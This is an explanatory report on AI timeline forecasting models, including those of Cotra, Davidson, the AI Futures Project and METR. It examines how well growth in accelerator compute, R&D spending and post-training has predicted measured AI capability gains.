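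If these delays came only from adding CPUs and graphics chips to the count, they would not be real, because developers would have the same accelerators as before and could train the same models. A forecaster who starts from a combined total must therefore let the developer's share of it rise. If accelerators grow 2.5-fold a year and the total grows 2.0-fold, a developer with a constant share of the accelerators has a share of the total that grows 1.25-fold a year, and 2.0 × 1.25 gives the original 2.5. Starting from accelerators is simpler because it avoids this adjustment.

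The fivefold rate in the last row already includes the developer's growing share of the world's chips and its longer training runs, so multiplying it by a growing share would count the same growth twice.

### Cotra's biological anchors

A forecast also needs a threshold, meaning the amount of effective compute at which AI would gain some ability. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra estimated in a 2020 report how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and then when a developer would have that much effective compute. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and her median date was 2050.

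Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which resembles Cotra's, estimates the compute for a training run by multiplying the money a developer would spend by the operations each dollar buys. For instance, $1 billion at 10¹⁸ operations per dollar buys 10²⁷ operations. If better algorithms have cut the compute needed tenfold since the base year, the run has 10²⁸ operations of effective compute. The probability of transformative AI in a given year then depends on how likely this amount is to be enough.

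This calculation depends on the price of hardware that can train the model, which in practice means accelerators. It does not use the world's compute stock, so counting CPUs in that stock would not change the result. The same appears to be true of Cotra's forecast.

Cotra's date now looks too late, mainly because algorithms seem to have improved faster than she assumed. The writer Scott Alexander, cited by Epoch AI, argues that this underestimate may have added more than a decade to her forecast. Her own more recent estimate is probably in the 2030s.

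### Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach in a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His threshold was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that could readily do about 100% of cognitive tasks. He stated the compute requirement as the amount that would have been enough with 2020 algorithms.

Davidson mainly added the period before AGI, when AI can already do part of the work of AI research. In his summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he guesses that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. He interpolates between these two points to estimate what share of tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. As that share rises, AI contributes more to improving chips and algorithms, so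 effective compute grows faster.

Without that feedback, the gap is simple to convert into time. If training compute grows 5-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and crosses a 10,000-fold gap in 3.4 years. Once the largest runs can grow only 2.5-fold a year, the same gap takes 4.6 years, assuming algorithms improve at the same rate.

With Davidson's original settings, the model gave a date of 2040 for AGI. The AI Futures Project says that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The 10,000-fold gap is still a best guess. Like Cotra, Davidson measures the training requirement in operations and does not appear to count the world's CPUs separately.

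*GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, comes closer to using the world total. It maps the stock of effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can automate, then estimates how automation affects output and further investment. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034.

### The AI Futures Project's timelines model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, updates its model several times a year. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

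The model takes as input the leading developer's own compute, measured in H100-equivalents, so it does not count CPUs. It splits this compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Experiments and coding together determine how fast algorithms improve, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. As it grows, AI can do more of the coding, and faster coding speeds up research.

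Fewer chips therefore mean both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. When the AI Futures Project released this model in December 2025, its typical date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, was about five years later than in the model behind AI 2027. About one of those years came from projecting slower growth in the leading developer's compute and staff, and another came from including experiment compute, which the old model left out.

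The original threshold used the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether progress towards it will speed up. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo found that assuming steady exponential growth instead of accelerating growth delayed his forecast date by five years, to 2034.

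In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the threshold. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They expect the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 to double at a fairly regular pace. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess over 1 must then grow from 1 to 19:

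log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 = about 21 months

That is spring 2028, counting from summer 2026. But the present uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found only 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold, which METR thinks is too low. If the true figure is 1.04, the excess over 1 has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings, or about 45 months.

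Compute enters that formula through the doubling time. Suppose effective compute now grows 15-fold a year, with training compute growing 5-fold and efficiency improving 3-fold. It then grows about 3.1-fold in five months, so if the excess doubles every five months, each doubling requires a 3.1-fold increase in effective compute. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, that increase would take 6.7 months, and the 21 months would become about 28. The delay would be longer if fewer experiments also slowed algorithmic progress.

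In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The summer update shortened the group's timelines slightly further. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote that update, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, but lowered it to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group had not updated its compute projections since December 2025, and Halstead now expects more investment than they assume.

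The forecasters say that all three thresholds (revenue, coding uplift and time horizon) lead to similar dates, and that they tried not to look at results while choosing their estimates. This agreement modestly supports the forecast, but the same people made all the estimates, and all three versions use the same compute projections.

| Model | Compute input | Threshold | Are CPUs counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
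| Cotra, 2020 | Training compute one developer could afford | Effective compute to train something like a human brain | Apparently not |
| Davidson, 2023 | Compute for training and for AI research | AI that can do about 100% of cognitive tasks | Apparently not |
| AI Futures Project, 2025–2026 | The leading developer's H100-equivalents | AI worth more to a developer than all its human coders | No |

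Leaving out CPUs is reasonable for training, but less so for research by AI agents, which need CPUs to run their tools. If CPUs remain scarce, automation could speed up research less than these models project.

### A version simple enough to check

The full AI Futures model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces it to eight, which makes the effect of hardware growth easier to see. It has two equations:

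rate of improvement in S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so L ÷ (1 − f) doubles. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

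The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into the share of tasks automated. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets the curve's steepness. If 1/v is 3, each 20-fold increase in effective compute multiplies the ratio of automated to remaining tasks by about 2.7.

METR assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026. If it could do a third, the ratio of tasks it could do to tasks it couldn't was 0.5. At 99% automation the ratio is 99, which is 198 times higher. Each 20-fold increase in effective compute multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, so reaching 99% takes 5.3 such increases, or about an 8 million-fold increase in total. METR's starting rates are 2.6-fold annual growth in hardware and 5-fold annual gains in efficiency, so effective compute grows 13-fold a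 year. If that rate stayed constant, AI would reach 99% in 6.2 years, in early 2032.

METR's own simulations also have a median in 2032, although their rates change over time. Algorithms improve faster as AI does more of the research, while hardware growth slows after 2029, to 2-fold in 2030 and eventually 1.25-fold. METR describes its parameter values as educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact date.

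With hardware growth of 2.0 instead of 2.6, the constant-rate calculation gives 6.9 years, about eight months longer. The steepness of the automation curve affects the forecast much more. METR considers values of 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 plausible, and with hardware growth at 2.6, those two values give early 2029 and the second half of 2034.

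## How well has compute growth predicted AI progress?

Growth in computing power has predicted the direction of AI progress well but its speed poorly. New accelerator compute grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, yet the best AI models have improved faster since this slowdown. Growth in OpenAI's own compute did not slow, which helps explain why progress continued. The speed-up probably came from new training methods, which got more out of compute and gave developers new uses for it.

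### Slower chip growth, faster progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Its scale is arbitrary, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best score among reasoning models has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 among other models.

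These rates cover overlapping periods, because the series for other models continues to February 2025. An earlier Epoch AI comparison, which splits the scores by date, gives about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The pace roughly doubled in both comparisons.

The table compares the best score of any model with growth in the world's stock of accelerators.

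| Period | Rise in the best ECI score | Growth in accelerator stock |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | 0.3 points | 5.6× (2023) |
| February 2024 to February 2025 | 16.2 points | 4.4× (2024) |
| February 2025 to February 2026 | 13.6 points | 3.1× (2025) |

The best score hardly moved in the year when the stock of computing power grew fastest. Measurement error may hide some progress, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

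### Delay and the developers' share

Part of the mismatch comes from the delay between the sale of chips and the release of models trained on them. Installing chips in a data centre may take one or two quarters, and training then takes months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Chips sold in late 2023 would therefore mostly have contributed to models released from the second half of 2024 onward.

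Compute growth matches progress better when each year's growth is compared with the following year's rise in scores. Growth of 5.6-fold preceded a 16-point rise, and growth of 4.4-fold preceded a 14-point rise. But two pairs of numbers are little evidence, and the same delay implies that progress should have slowed in 2026, after the stock's growth fell to 3.1-fold. Instead, the best score rose another 6.3 points between February and June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That is about 18 points a year, although four months is a short period.

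The leading developers' share of the world's chips also matters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) implies that OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, so its growth sped up slightly while growth in the world's stock slowed.

However, OpenAI used a growing part of this compute to serve customers. Research and development (R&D), which includes training, took more than half of it in 2024 and about half in 2025. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose 1.8-fold, from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. If each dollar bought 1.5 times as much computing power, its R&D compute grew about 2.7-fold. The developers' share can therefore explain why progress didn't slow with the world total, but not why it sped up.

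### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The timing of the acceleration suggests that reasoning models contributed to it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI examined four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well each predicted the results of later models.

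Progress sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictions for those three came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted progress nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the work that developers have recently trained models to do. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

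Reasoning models combined several changes, including more reinforcement learning and longer answers. Both use compute, so compute is partly behind these gains too. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for the post-training that follows. From that ratio, a tenfold increase in post-training raises total training compute by 9% (from 101 units to 110). A second tenfold increase raises it by a further 82% (to 200 units). Developers could therefore expand reinforcement learning very quickly for a while without making training runs much larger.

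Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would stop being a small addition to total training compute after about eight months. The continued rise of the ECI in 2026 suggests that other improvements have followed or that total training compute has started to grow faster again, but developers publish too little to show which.

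Better algorithms could have produced the speed-up without any change in compute growth, and the new reasoning methods were an algorithmic advance. Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency are too uncertain to show on their own whether efficiency improved faster in 2024.

### Does the index exaggerate the speed-up?

The size of the speed-up depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that the ECI grew 90% faster from April 2024, while METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. The three measures that sped up also lean towards mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

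There is also no natural unit of ability. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, using this formula:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

σ is again an S-shaped curve, and a sets how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it. This puts easy and hard tests on one scale, but it doesn't ensure that ten points near the top are worth as much in practice as ten points lower down. The index may therefore exaggerate how much progress sped up, but it is unlikely to have created the whole effect, because the time horizon sped up as well.

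### Does more compute make better models?

The best evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which are equations fitted to experiments. Researchers train many models that differ in size and in amount of training text. They then measure each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. A well-known version is the Chinchilla formula, from 2022:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

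N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the loss falls smoothly towards E, the part that no amount of training can remove. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. Because the researchers choose N and D themselves, these results show cause and effect in a way that a historical trend can't. But the formula predicts loss, which is an imperfect guide to a model's ability to do a job.

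Meta's Llama 3.1 models provide a rough check on how ability rises with compute. Meta trained three sizes on the same text, so their training compute rose in proportion to their number of weights. The gain per tenfold increase in compute, shown below, is the rise in ECI score divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which compute grew.

| Change in model size | Increase in compute | Rise in ECI score | Rise per tenfold increase |
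|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion to 70 billion weights | 8.8× | 10.1 points | 10.8 points |
| 70 billion to 405 billion weights | 5.8× | 3.5 points | 4.6 points |

Both increases in compute raised the score, but the second raised it less than half as much per tenfold increase. One likely reason is that Meta did not train the largest model on more text to match its size. The scores of the two larger models also have overlapping error intervals, so it is uncertain how much the gain shrank.

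### Compute and the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* links compute to METR's time horizon through a two-step model. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves as developers run more experiments, which also take compute. Once the growth rates have settled, the result is:

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth in compute

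Growth here means how fast the logarithm increases. γ measures how much training compute lengthens the time horizon when algorithms stay the same, and r measures how much algorithmic progress speeds up with more experiments. If both are constant, halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon.

The researchers estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute lengthens the tasks a model can complete about 2.8-fold (10 to the power 0.454). From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate, so tasks became about ten times as long for each tenfold increase in compute. In the researchers' model, the remaining factor of 3.5 comes from better algorithms, found through the experiments that the extra compute allowed.

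This result assumes that developers keep dividing their R&D compute between training and experiments in about the same proportion, and that compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. The second assumption rules out a future in which AI researchers improve algorithms rapidly without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth lowering time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

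The researchers then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI models will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If compute growth halves after three years, a milestone that was four years away takes five years, because its last year of progress takes two. A milestone that was six years away takes nine.

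If each tenfold increase in compute also brings a smaller gain than the last, the delays grow, from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50% reliability. But both dates for one-month tasks may be too late, because the calculation assumes the steady seven-month doubling of 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI has since found that the trend sped up in late 2024.

### Correlation between two growing trends

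One objection is that any two quantities with steady exponential growth will correlate almost perfectly, because both are straight lines on a logarithmic chart. OpenAI's staff has also grown steadily, by about 1.6-fold a year, and would fit the time-horizon trend about as well as its compute does. The historical match therefore cannot show whether compute, staff growth or neither caused the progress.

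The best reply is to compare models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* does this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family came out together, so time cannot explain the differences between them. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explains 91% of the variation in time horizon within the groups. Using the Chinchilla formula to correct for models trained on too little or too much text for their size raises the figure to 95%.

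This answers much of the objection for training compute, though the sample is small and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The forecast depends just as much on more research compute leading to better algorithms, which the test can't show because it doesn't cover experiments.

A slowdown in one developer's R&D compute, with no matching change in its staff, would be a stronger test. The slowdown in world chip sales after 2023 isn't such a test, because OpenAI's compute kept growing.

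### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is a useful test because it probably broke OpenAI's pattern of using about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the one before. Another 100-fold increase would have taken about 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier.

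If GPT-4.5's training chips ran at 40% of the H100's 16-bit rating, their estimated number and training time imply between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 6 to 28 times the estimate for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from two months earlier. GPT-5, released later, scored 150. A forecast based only on the size of the final training run would have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Avoiding that error would have required knowing in advance how much the new methods would help.

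Epoch AI attributes the result to the low cost of post-training. The new methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, developers could match a model that needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new methods. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

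OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were catching up. A choice made under time pressure is weak evidence that scaling was dead, a claim many commentators had made by then.

The result also depends on which compute is counted. GPT-5's final training run was smaller, but OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it once experiments are included, since its R&D spending on compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Total R&D compute therefore correctly predicts that GPT-5 would be an improvement, while final-run compute does not. Total R&D compute is harder to use in forecasts because developers seldom disclose it and one experiment can contribute to several models.

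In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. This is hard to check because little is known about the training compute of leading models since early 2025.

### OpenAI's forecast from 2018

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in 2018 as "AI and Compute", found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. OpenAI gave no figure for later years but wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end in the short term.

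The trend ended almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a forum post, estimates that compute for the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the old trend implied about ten doublings. The comparison slightly overstates the slowdown because the 2018 record holder, one of the AlphaGo systems, was an unusual case. Language models started from much smaller runs and still had room to grow.

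Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had argued within weeks that such growth would soon become unaffordable, and the arithmetic supports this. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars. If the computing power used in those runs grew tenfold a year, and the computing power each dollar bought grew 1.4-fold a year, the cost of the hardware would rise from $5 million to about $93 billion in five years.

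Growth later resumed at a slower pace. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. At tenfold a year, it would have grown about 500,000-fold. OpenAI was right that large increases were still to come, but extending its trend line would have overestimated them about 50-fold.

AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* also warned against treating the trend as a sign that much more capable systems would arrive soon. It pointed out that the data covered only the best-funded projects, and that progress might depend more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

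### AI 2027's compute forecast

In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast that the world's stock of AI accelerators would grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s that spring to 100 million by the end of 2027. Its yearly totals give a similar rate of about 2.27-fold a year, from 8.5 million at the end of 2024 to 100 million three years later.

| Date | AI 2027 (million H100e) | Epoch AI, chips sold (million H100e) | Epoch AI, chips running (million H100e) |
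|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 1.6 | – |
| End of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 | – |
| End of 2025 | 18 | About 20 | 12 to 16 |
| Mid-2026 | About 27 (interpolated) | About 33 | 20 to 26 |
| End of 2026 | 40 | – | – |
| End of 2027 | 100 | – | – |

The first two rows are estimates of the past, and the forecast starts in 2025. Its total was about 10% below Epoch AI's estimate of chips sold by the end of that year and about 20% below by mid-2026. AI 2027 describes its totals as available compute, and they are slightly above the estimates of chips in operation. These errors are small for a forecast of such a fast-growing quantity.

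AI 2027 predicted the total stock of computing power more accurately than its growth rate. It expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, while Epoch AI finds that it tripled. The predicted total was still close because AI 2027 started from a higher estimate for 2024. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold will reach about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 and nearly 140 million a year later, well above the forecast of 100 million.

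AI 2027 also forecast that the leading developer's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, its estimate of 460,000 H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2024 would rise to about 1.6 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for that date is 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The compute forecast has been close so far, but that is no evidence for the scenario's much more uncertain claims about what AI would be able to do.

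### Compute, algorithms or data?

Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". Scaling laws, the Llama and Qwen comparisons, and the amount of compute developers spend on experiments all support this description. On this view, better algorithms also come largely from compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

People who give more credit to algorithms and data can point to the slow growth of the best models' final training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year. At the rates from the Llama table, that growth would directly add only about one or two ECI points a year. Even fivefold growth would add only three to eight points, so most of the recent rise must have come from something else.

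OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in August 2025, is a more extreme example. It scored 136.8 on the ECI, almost the same as GPT-4.5, though the 90% interval is wide, from 128 to 139. Its training compute was 400 to 1,900 times less than the estimates for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI distilled it from larger models, the comparison also overstates algorithmic progress.

Claims that returns to compute are falling can mean that each extra dollar brings a smaller gain, or that each tenfold increase in compute does. The first is true, and scaling laws have always implied it, because each similar improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. The second is disputed, though the Llama results and some levelling off in the time-horizon data suggest that it may be true. But the weaker gains at the highest levels of compute partly reflect a shortage of training text, and GPT-4.5's modest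 score came just as developers had found a way to improve models with less compute.

The evidence best fits a mixed view, in which compute limits how many experiments and how much training a developer can run, while new methods determine how much progress that compute produces in a given year. This would explain why progress sped up in 2024 without faster growth in chips. If this view is right, slower growth in R&D compute would probably slow progress, though perhaps with a delay and by less than the strict proportional model predicts.

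### A predictor that includes CPUs

These studies and forecasts use accelerator stocks, the arithmetic in training runs, or one developer's R&D compute, and none tests a total that includes CPUs. OpenAI argued in 2018 that the compute used to train a single model was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. It thought the world's total was less relevant because only so many chips could usefully work on one model.

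Older data suggest that a combined total would have poorly predicted even the compute used in AI. OpenAI later extended its series back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. At that rate it would have grown about 1,400-fold between 1986 and 2007, while Hilbert and López's total for the world's general-purpose and specialised chips grew about 270,000-fold. The early training figures are accurate only to within about a factor of ten, but an error of that size is much too small to explain the gap. After 2012, training compute began to grow tenfold a year, far faster than the world's total plausibly did.
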